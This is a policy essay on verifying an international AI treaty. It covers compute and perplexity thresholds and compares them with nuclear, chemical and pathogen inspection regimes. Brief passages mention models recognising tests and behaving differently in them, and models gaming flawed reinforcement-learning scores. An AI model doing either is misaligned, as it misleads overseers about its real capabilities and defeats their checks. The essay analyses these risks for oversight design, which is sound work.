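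A limit on training is hard to enforce if anyone can own the necessary chips privately, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Measuring capacity this way avoids arguments about which chips count as AI chips. The draft sets a matching limit on memory. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if a fast enough network connects them or if they work on the same job. Owners may not move chips between sites to stay under the limit.

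Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but would take years to break the ban.

Numerical limits have worked well in arms control because they leave less to argue about. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so they did not have to define a "large" bomb. A limit on training compute is also numerical, but compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

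### How a compute limit ages

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

Now apply the threefold yearly gain in efficiency behind the draft treaty's restrictions on research, a rate that Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. The limit stays the same, but training an equally capable model gets easier:

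| Years later | Compute needed | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 290 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 | 3,700 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 410 |

After a year, a developer can train a model as capable as one trained at the old limit while using much less computing power. The work also becomes easier to hide because it needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On those estimates, a training run that is impossible to hide today might be possible to hide in three years.

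The body could keep lowering the limit, as the draft treaty allows. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Each cut would also cover more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to the treaty's 10^24 in a little over four years to keep covering the same capabilities.

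The threefold figure may already be too low. METR recently investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This doesn't measure training efficiency, since capabilities also improve when developers buy more chips. But if efficiency gains have sped up just as much, the yearly factor is now about nine, and the five years in the table become two and a half. Progress also comes in jumps. The 2024 study estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

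There is some direct evidence that a limit of 10^26 FLOP is already out of date. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. A body that monitored only models above that limit would have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers.

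### Limits on what a model can do

A limit on capability would not become outdated in this way. States could agree, for instance, to ban training any model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, however little compute the training took.

It is hard to decide coverage by what a model can do, because developers usually find that out by testing it, and by then the weights exist and someone could steal them. Some abilities are also impossible to test safely. No inspector could check by experiment whether an AI meets the draft treaty's definition of superintelligence, so in practice the treaty relies on compute instead. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. As with the American biology policy, people would also argue about borderline cases, such as how much help an amateur has to get before it counts.

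### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies somewhere between compute and capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each word or fragment of a word, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed:

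log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct next fragment)

N is the number of fragments. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct fragment probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

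He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible condition is having a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version, with a series of limits that could rise as safety methods improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they called perplexity, combined with other tests, the most promising basis for the limits.

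Perplexity's main advantage is that it measures the result of training. A developer with a more efficient method can stay under a compute limit, but a model that predicts better gets a better score however it was trained. Developers also track the score during training, so they could stop before reaching a set limit.

Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody worries about text prediction itself. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability. The biggest problem is that perplexity ignores post-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years of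 rapid progress separate them.

Kaplan made the same objection with numbers on 4 December, in a reply that IT之家 reported. He set the scores of OpenAI's models beside Anthropic's internal version of an index of overall ability:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
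| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to game the measure. They might rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to score well without doing what its developers want.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the o3 example is hard to answer. It shows that perplexity cannot be the only limit. It doesn't show that perplexity is useless, and since GPT-5.3 OpenAI's scores have been improving quickly again, so the measure probably captures more of current progress than it did in 2024 and 2025. Kaplan would combine several checks:

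- capability tests on finished models;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors based at the companies;
- a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

A more basic drawback for an international body is that outsiders cannot check perplexity scores, which come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. To check a score, inspectors would need access to the model and a test text that the developer had never seen, whereas outsiders can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs. So compute, despite its faults, is still the better guide to which buildings to visit, and perplexity and capability tests would be more useful once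 inspectors were inside.

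## How nuclear and chemical inspections work

Many plans for AI inspections borrow from nuclear inspections because nuclear inspectors have the most practice at checking whether an agreement is being kept. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that people who borrow from them often confuse two practices. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while under arms control treaties, rival states check each other's weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The draft superintelligence treaty follows the Votkinsk model more than the IAEA's, since it would have American and Chinese inspectors at the same site.

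### A year of IAEA safeguards

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It declares what it has and where, and sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the design of each nuclear facility. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the design information includes the layout, the form and amount of the material, its route through the plant, and the operator's accounting methods. The country must send a first version as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the drawings with the actual building. From this they work out where someone could remove material, and so where to measure it and place cameras.

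Accounting for uranium works much like accounting for money. Over a period of about a year, the operator works out:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

If the material consists of separate objects, such as fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and none should be missing. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for, because every measurement has some error and a little material always sticks in the pipes. The agency therefore needs to know how large a loss would matter. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, stresses that these figures allow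 for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

Measurement error becomes a serious problem at the largest plants. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel and measures it to within 1%. The error could be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a thief who took 8 kg over the year could easily go unnoticed. Accounting can't rule out a theft of that size, so the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and inspectors who are there much of the time.

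The agency also has to notice a theft soon enough for other countries to do something about it. It starts from the "conversion time", its estimate of how long a country would need to turn stolen material into metal parts for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time to detection should roughly match it. The agency's traditional goals are in the last column:

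| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the two columns don't match. By the agency's own estimates, a country that took metal the day after a monthly check could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. Building a bomb could take longer, because the estimates assume that the country has already built and tested its secret workshops and made the rest of the bomb, and they leave out assembly time. The agency may also accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. But the one-month goal is a compromise between how quickly metal can be made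 into bomb parts and how many visits an agency can make. The IAEA (2025) reported to its board that it had reminded Iran of that goal by letter in July 2025.

Between visits, the agency monitors sites with seals and cameras. A seal is a tag that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. One common type is a small metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches inside. The agency photographs the pattern before use and checks it against the photograph afterwards. Cameras in tamper-evident boxes take pictures often enough that nobody could move a heavy fuel container between two shots. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. It also carried out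 nearly 3,000 checks in the field. Software now helps review the footage, but the IAEA's workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) concluded that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend findings to the agency.

Inspectors seldom measure everything. They pick items at random, so the operator can't know in advance which ones they will check. For example, a cheat might have to replace ten of the 100 fuel assemblies in a store with dummies to collect a significant quantity. Inspectors who tested seven at random would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one dummy, and they would need to test twenty for a 90% chance. The glossary's example of an inspection plan for fresh fuel uses a 50% chance of finding a gross defect. That might be enough to deter a government from risking its whole bomb project.

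Each year the IAEA uses the evidence it has gathered to reach conclusions about individual countries. In 2024 it did so for 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old form of the "small quantities protocol", which excuses countries with very little nuclear material from most reports and inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, considers the old form too limited for the agency to reach a credible conclusion.

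### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1990s, these conclusions covered only the material that a country had declared. Inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both at sites that Iraq had never reported and in other Tuwaitha buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

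After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country. With help from a defector and foreign intelligence, they found equipment for enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks taking some of the equipment away. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had also planned to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel to make a bomb.

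The accounts of declared material had been accurate all along, so better measurements would not have exposed the programme. The agency needed to ask about more things and go to more places. It already had the power to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but that was a drastic step, and North Korea refused one in 1993. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a country can sign on top of its first. It adds four main things:

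- Countries declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can enter any building on such a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection.
- They can also visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the country has reported.
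- They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory able to identify single particles of enriched uranium.

Swabs are particularly useful because they make a cover-up difficult. A country can remove machines overnight, but it can't easily remove every microscopic particle of the material that went through them.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 countries have brought it into force. Inspectors need a reason related to nuclear work to visit a site, and the protocol may not cover bomb design that involves no nuclear material. Where the protocol applies and the evidence is good enough, the agency can reach its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material, not just the declared part, is in peaceful use. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received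 this conclusion for the fourth year running.

### Chemical inspections

The OPCW's inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a job that ended in 2023. Their other job, checking civilian industry, is closer to what an inspectorate for biology or AI would do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides chemicals into groups according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

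| Group | Example | When a plant must be on its country's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost any production, except laboratories that make under 100 grams a year for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | Above 1 tonne a year for most chemicals in the group |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that is now used to make plastics | Above 30 tonnes a year |
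| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year |

An office in each member country collects the figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW every year. Inspectors then visit some of the plants, with 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and ordinary plants.

OPCW inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. They don't try to account for all phosgene, as the IAEA does for plutonium, because industry makes millions of tonnes of it and even a tiny measurement error could hide enough for an attack. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW made about 240 industry visits a year among nearly 5,000 plants, an average of about one visit per plant every twenty years, although it visited riskier plants more often. For an ordinary chemical plant, the main deterrent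 is that managers don't know when it will be inspected.

Companies accepted these visits partly because of managed access, which limits what inspectors can see without preventing them from doing their job. The host can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of showing them every room. It can also restrict the inspectors' instrument to comparing a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention, which shows whether any of them is present without revealing the company's secret formula. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't violating the convention there.

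Routine visits go only to declared plants. For anything else the convention has the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory. It works like this:

1. The accusing state sends its evidence to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so. The accused country has no veto.
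3. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
4. The team travels to the site and watches vehicles leaving it while the two sides negotiate over access.
5. The team must get inside the perimeter within 108 hours of landing, under managed access, and can then stay for up to 84 hours.

Formally, this right is stronger than any of the IAEA's routine powers, and much stronger than the draft AI treaty's version, which the United States or China could block alone. But through 2024, 27 years after the convention took effect, no state had ever requested such an inspection, even though the United States had publicly accused several members of cheating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the influence of powerful allies. A simpler reason is that if inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused appears innocent, which makes a request unattractive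 to a state whose evidence comes from secret sources. The right may still deter some cheating, though it becomes less credible each year that nobody uses it.

A guilty country could have five days between the warning of an inspection and the search. That might be acceptable for nerve agents, whose traces can survive in soil and concrete, but someone could sterilise a flask of bacteria in under an hour and delete a file in seconds.

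### Two attempts to apply the record to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She sorted them into three streams, according to whether the information comes from the country itself, the agency's own fieldwork, or other sources such as news reports and other governments. The agency gains confidence by comparing the streams, because a false declaration would also have to match the samples and satellite images. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models and for computing hardware, then judged how feasible it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be built.

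She discusses three in detail. The most feasible is a public database like the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. Software tags each item and ranks its relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. An AI version would not need any government's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers is the next most feasible, since they already publish some information about their models. The least feasible of the three is a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the nuclear inventory.

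These ratings are one researcher's judgment of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would catch. The database would be easy to introduce because it uses only public information, but for the same reason it would miss a training run that a government kept secret. The inventory is rated low mostly because no existing body has the power to demand it. That matters little to anyone designing such a body, and the inventory is probably the most useful of the three tools.

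The Uppsala review of arms control treaties also looked at national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. Ten clauses forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and seven forbid hiding things from them. All seventeen are in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many members should have similar clauses, since governments would probably do some of the monitoring of power use and chips themselves. That seems sensible, although the precedent is narrow. The examples they give are all treaties between Washington and Moscow, which both had satellites and good reason to protect them, and such clauses do little for a country that has no satellites.

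They also name three ways the comparison with arms control fails. AI companies pay far more than inspectorates do, which would make it hard to hire and keep inspectors. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so finding them doesn't establish a violation. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, so the rules for inspecting it would need constant revision.

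### The case against the nuclear analogy

Academics and company leaders often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche attacked the comparison in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Digi24's summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, they argue that authorities can track and count the material for a bomb, while people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. This is their most important objection for inspectors. Private companies under commercial pressure also do most AI development, and AI has uses in nearly every industry. AI has also not yet caused an event terrible enough to make governments act, as Hiroshima did.

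They also doubt that the nuclear system deserves its reputation. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, translated by Minval Politika, they point out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and that Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway, and the world got through the Cuban missile crisis partly by luck.

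This history is a good reason not to expect a treaty to stop a determined government, but a weaker reason to doubt inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had no commitment under it to break, and the IAEA had no right to search them for weapons programmes. The four cases show that an AI agreement would be worth little if the countries most able to build dangerous systems stayed out. Panda makes a similar point in his essay with McKeon, where they write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. He still thinks AI researchers can learn a lot from nuclear verification.

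War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful AI capability for everyone to use and improve. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear analogy raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

The usual proposal for AI is that inspectors should monitor chips. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a column by a former American nuclear war planner, accepts that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and that anyone can copy weights, so it recommends controls on advanced chips and large training clusters, which are scarce. In the IAEA's terms, a chip is an item, which inspectors can count individually. An inventory of chips could therefore be exactly right, unlike one of plutonium solution,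 some of which sticks in the pipes.

This answers the objection for training but not for models that already exist. Even for training, an inspector who has counted every chip still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Inspectors could also have very little time to detect a violation. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a developer who diverted 1,000 of them could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, about as long as the IAEA allows itself to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium. With 10,000, it would take three days. Monthly visits would be far too slow to catch this, so a body enforcing such a limit would need instruments running all the time, with human visits mainly to check them.

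### What inspectors can count, sense and trace

The methods above depend on physical facts about uranium and chemicals, some of which have no equivalent for microbes or software:

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can they sense it? | Can they trace where it came from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Yes. They count fuel assemblies and weigh the rest, with some error | Yes. It gives off radiation and leaves particles that swabs pick up | Often. The mix of isotopes gives clues, and countries report transfers |
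| Chemicals | Roughly, by the tonne. Small amounts disappear in the errors | Yes, with a sample. Some agents leave lasting traces | Sometimes, from trade records and impurities |
| Microbes | No. One vial can become any amount | Only nearby, with a sample and usually a test for the right microbe. Many also occur in nature | Sometimes. Comparing genomes can suggest a source but may not prove it |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Large clusters, from their heat and power use. Small ones are hard to find | Partly, from sales records, until someone resells or smuggles them |
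| Model weights | No. Copies are identical and cost almost nothing | No. A stored file gives off no signal | Rarely, and hardly at all after publication |

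## Inspecting pathogen laboratories

Inspectors of pathogen laboratories cannot count microbes, so they look mainly at buildings, paperwork and staff. Nearly all of them work for national governments and check whether laboratories operate safely. A few international teams have also tried to determine whether a laboratory's work was peaceful, which is much harder.

### Smallpox: two laboratories and a committee

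The closest thing to an international licence for pathogen research covers only the smallpox virus. After vaccination ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or gave them up. Only the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state institute near Novosibirsk, may now keep the virus. A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, requires both to be inspected every two years, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*.

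A committee that WHO convened in 1999 oversees all research with live variola virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Scientists at the two repositories submit proposals, and a subcommittee decides which to approve. WHO reported after the committee's October 2014 meeting that every live-virus project the subcommittee approved for 2013–14 extended earlier work. The research must benefit public health, and *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) adds that any resulting drugs, vaccines or tests must be available to all WHO members. WHO's plan for 2020–2023 specified how many virus samples to sequence.

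The committee has also considered riskier work. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that in 2004 the committee favoured letting the two teams add a gene for a fluorescent protein to the virus, to help them test drugs. It also favoured letting other laboratories work with fragments of up to 20% of the genome. The WHO still had to approve both.

Independent experts carry out the inspections, usually just after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. This timing lets them into areas that are hard to enter when staff are handling live virus, but they see little of the research, and the hosts know well in advance when they are coming. During the latest visit, to Atlanta in April and May 2026, inspectors read documents, toured the facility and talked to staff. According to WHO (2026), they found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for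 a plan to deal with smaller points.

The two-year schedule has slipped. WHO lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none to Atlanta between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably explains much of this. But a gas explosion during repairs damaged part of VECTOR in September 2019, and the next listed inspection came four years later. Russian officials said there were no dangerous pathogens in the damaged area.

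Smallpox is about the easiest pathogen to inspect for. The virus has no natural host except people, so it no longer circulates. Vaccine makers use a different virus, so no company needs it, and inspectors have only two sites to visit, in Atlanta and Novosibirsk. Even so, inspection depends on every other laboratory having told the truth about what is in its freezers. In 2014 workers found old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Inspections of the two official sites could not have found these vials, which Garbuglia and colleagues date to between 1946 and 1964.

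### Polio: dozens of laboratories

Vaccine makers need poliovirus, so the WHO could not confine it to two places, as it did with smallpox. Two of the three wild types are extinct in nature, but dozens of laboratories and factories still keep them. Each government decides which of its facilities may keep the virus, and a national authority audits them against a WHO standard. There are three certificates: one for taking part, an interim one, and a full one for facilities that meet the whole standard. An international commission reviews the national findings and must endorse each certificate.

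This spreads the work, and countries accept it more readily because their own officials do the inspecting. But those officials may be reluctant to fail an important national vaccine factory, and the commission sees mostly what they send it. The scheme has also moved slowly. Years after it began, many facilities had only the first certificate, which records little more than a commitment to get the others.

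Accidents have continued. Garbuglia and colleagues list a 2014 release of type 3 poliovirus into wastewater from a vaccine plant in Belgium. In 2022, routine sewage testing near a polio facility in Bilthoven, the Netherlands, detected the same type, and health officials traced it to an infected employee who had no symptoms. An audit of the facility's paperwork would probably have missed the infection. Regular sewage tests are cheap and can be done without entering the laboratory, but they detect only microbes that reach the sewage and that someone has thought to test for.

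### The American inspectorate

The Federal Select Agent Program covers far more microbes than either WHO scheme. Its rules also bind private companies, unlike the American research policy of July 2026, which works mainly through federal funding. An organisation that wants to hold a listed microbe or toxin must report what it will keep, where, for what work, and who will have access. The FBI checks those people's records. Inspectors visit before the organisation gets its first certificate and normally every three years after that, when it renews. They also visit in between, sometimes unannounced.

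A few experiments need separate approval, such as giving a listed microbe resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. In 2024 the program approved the only two such requests it received, both to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had clearance at the end of 2024, and that inspectors made 196 visits that year. They did not suspend or revoke any registrations. For 2025, the program reports 164 final inspection reports. Seven of those covered visits in 2024, and reports on 12 visits from December 2025 were still to come, which suggests about 169 inspections in 2025. A lapse in federal funding limited the program's work for 43 days that autumn. Inspectors found two problems serious enough that they demanded urgent action.

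In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 "releases", a category that includes needle pricks and spills outside a safety cabinet. None of the releases made anyone ill. One of the lost items was found, and the other eight cases were record-keeping errors, such as someone using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. If an international inspector found a vial missing, the cause would usually be the same kind of error.

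Unregistered laboratories, which the program doesn't routinely inspect, reported 190 of the 273 releases. Many hospital laboratories find out that a patient's sample contains a dangerous microbe only after a technician has handled it on an open bench.

Inspections like these take a lot of staff. The program makes nearly one visit a year for each registered organisation. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories. An international body that visited them at the same rate would make about 3,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the IAEA's field checks. This estimate is rough because the program's rate is per organisation, and one organisation may run several laboratories.

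### How many countries have rules

The latest Global BioLabs count, which King's College London published in 2023, included 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. An American audit, GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), reports operating BSL-4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan.

King's scored the 27 countries on their laws and regulations. Twenty-one scored high on biosafety (preventing accidents) and 12 on biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Only Canada scored high on oversight of dual-use research. India, which had announced four more BSL-4 laboratories, scored 5 out of 20 for biosafety.

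These scores measure written rules, and King's warns that they don't show how well a country enforces them. GAO did not assess enforcement either. The two comparisons can also give quite different impressions of the same country. King's gave China no points for dual-use oversight, whereas GAO found that Chinese documents included most of the extra precautions that the United States recommends for high-risk microbes and experiments.

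An inspectorate that visited only BSL-4 laboratories might miss the most disputed experiments. King's found 57 laboratories that use the label "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions. Scientists have used such laboratories to make viruses more harmful or transmissible and to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus. No international guidance defines the label, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention don't have to declare these laboratories.

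National rules often have exemptions too. South Africa has a BSL-4 laboratory but no statutory body to oversee dual-use research. Its universities oversee their own research, and Daily Maverick reports that hospital, law enforcement and private laboratories are exempt. Even in the United States, NIH's main biosafety rules cover genetic engineering but not all biohazards. A draft it published in August 2026 would extend them to all biohazards, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

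The WHO publishes a laboratory safety manual, but *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* points out that no global body regulates how countries apply it. Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent international auditor. Laboratories can already get certified under ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, but few countries require it and it doesn't fully cover building design. An auditor could do a lot to reduce accidents, since most come from mistakes in procedure, but it would be much less useful against a government that was lying.

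### What inspectors do, and what they can learn about intent

Suppose inspectors arrive at a vaccine plant that has declared work on anthrax. They want to know whether the plant is also making a weapon.

The team would probably start with the records, comparing the inventory with the freezers, and laboratory notebooks with purchases, shipments and orders for animals. If the plant has bought hundreds of animals for a study that nobody has written up, its staff should be able to explain why. But the records could match even if the plant had secretly grown a large batch of a pathogen. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so the plant could start from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone.

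Inspectors would next interview staff, preferably junior staff without their managers present. People who have rehearsed a cover story often disagree about details, such as who works on which floor. In January 1991, American and British experts were touring VECTOR when an employee told one of them that the institute was working with smallpox virus, although the only official Soviet stock was then in Moscow. Senior managers denied that the work was happening. The visitors learned more from the employee's remark than from the official tour, but one person's word is easy to dismiss, and the speaker may be punished.

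Inspectors can get some idea of what a plant could do from its equipment. They check how large the fermenters (tanks for growing bacteria) are and whether they suit the declared product. They also look for machines that dry cultures into powder and for chambers where animals breathe in microbes. All of this equipment has peaceful uses. Food companies dry bacteria for yoghurt, and vaccine researchers use the chambers to test whether a vaccine protects against inhaled anthrax. On the same Soviet tour, at Obolensk near Moscow, the visitors saw a test chamber with marks that they thought came from explosions, which would have been hard to reconcile with medical research. Their hosts offered an innocent explanation for the marks, and the visitors couldn't prove that there had been any explosions.

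Growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply, is the closest thing in biology to a material that inspectors can account for. A plant that makes a known number of vaccine doses needs a predictable amount of medium, so a large surplus suggests undeclared production. This check only works on an industrial scale. Viruses mostly grow in eggs or living cells, so they require different calculations.

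Inspectors can also check the records against how the plant treats its waste. If its sterilisers ran every night during months when it reported no production, it was probably growing something. But good biosafety requires killing any organisms in the waste before it leaves the building, so the drains will be clean whether or not the laboratory has broken the rules.

Finally, the team can swab surfaces and take samples from tanks and filters. Genetic tests can detect a microbe's DNA even after disinfectant has killed it, though thorough cleaning can remove the DNA too. Finding anthrax at this plant would mean nothing because the plant has declared it, but finding plague bacteria would matter a lot. Inspectors can also sequence what they find. A strain resistant to several antibiotics would be hard to explain in a vaccine plant, though it might be part of a project to test new drugs.

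Biodefence researchers sometimes grow dangerous strains and expose animals to them in order to test protection, which is also what someone developing a weapon would do. Inspectors therefore look for things that the stated purpose doesn't explain, such as too much material or a building they aren't allowed to enter, and ask about them until they can judge whether the explanation is credible.

### Growth medium in Iraq

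UN inspectors did this in Iraq, and it took them four years. The weapons search after the 1991 Gulf War included germ weapons, and the Security Council assigned that part to a special commission called UNSCOM. Iraq admitted to some military germ research but denied making weapons. In 1991, inspectors first visited Al Hakam, a large, isolated plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, which Iraqi officials said made animal feed.

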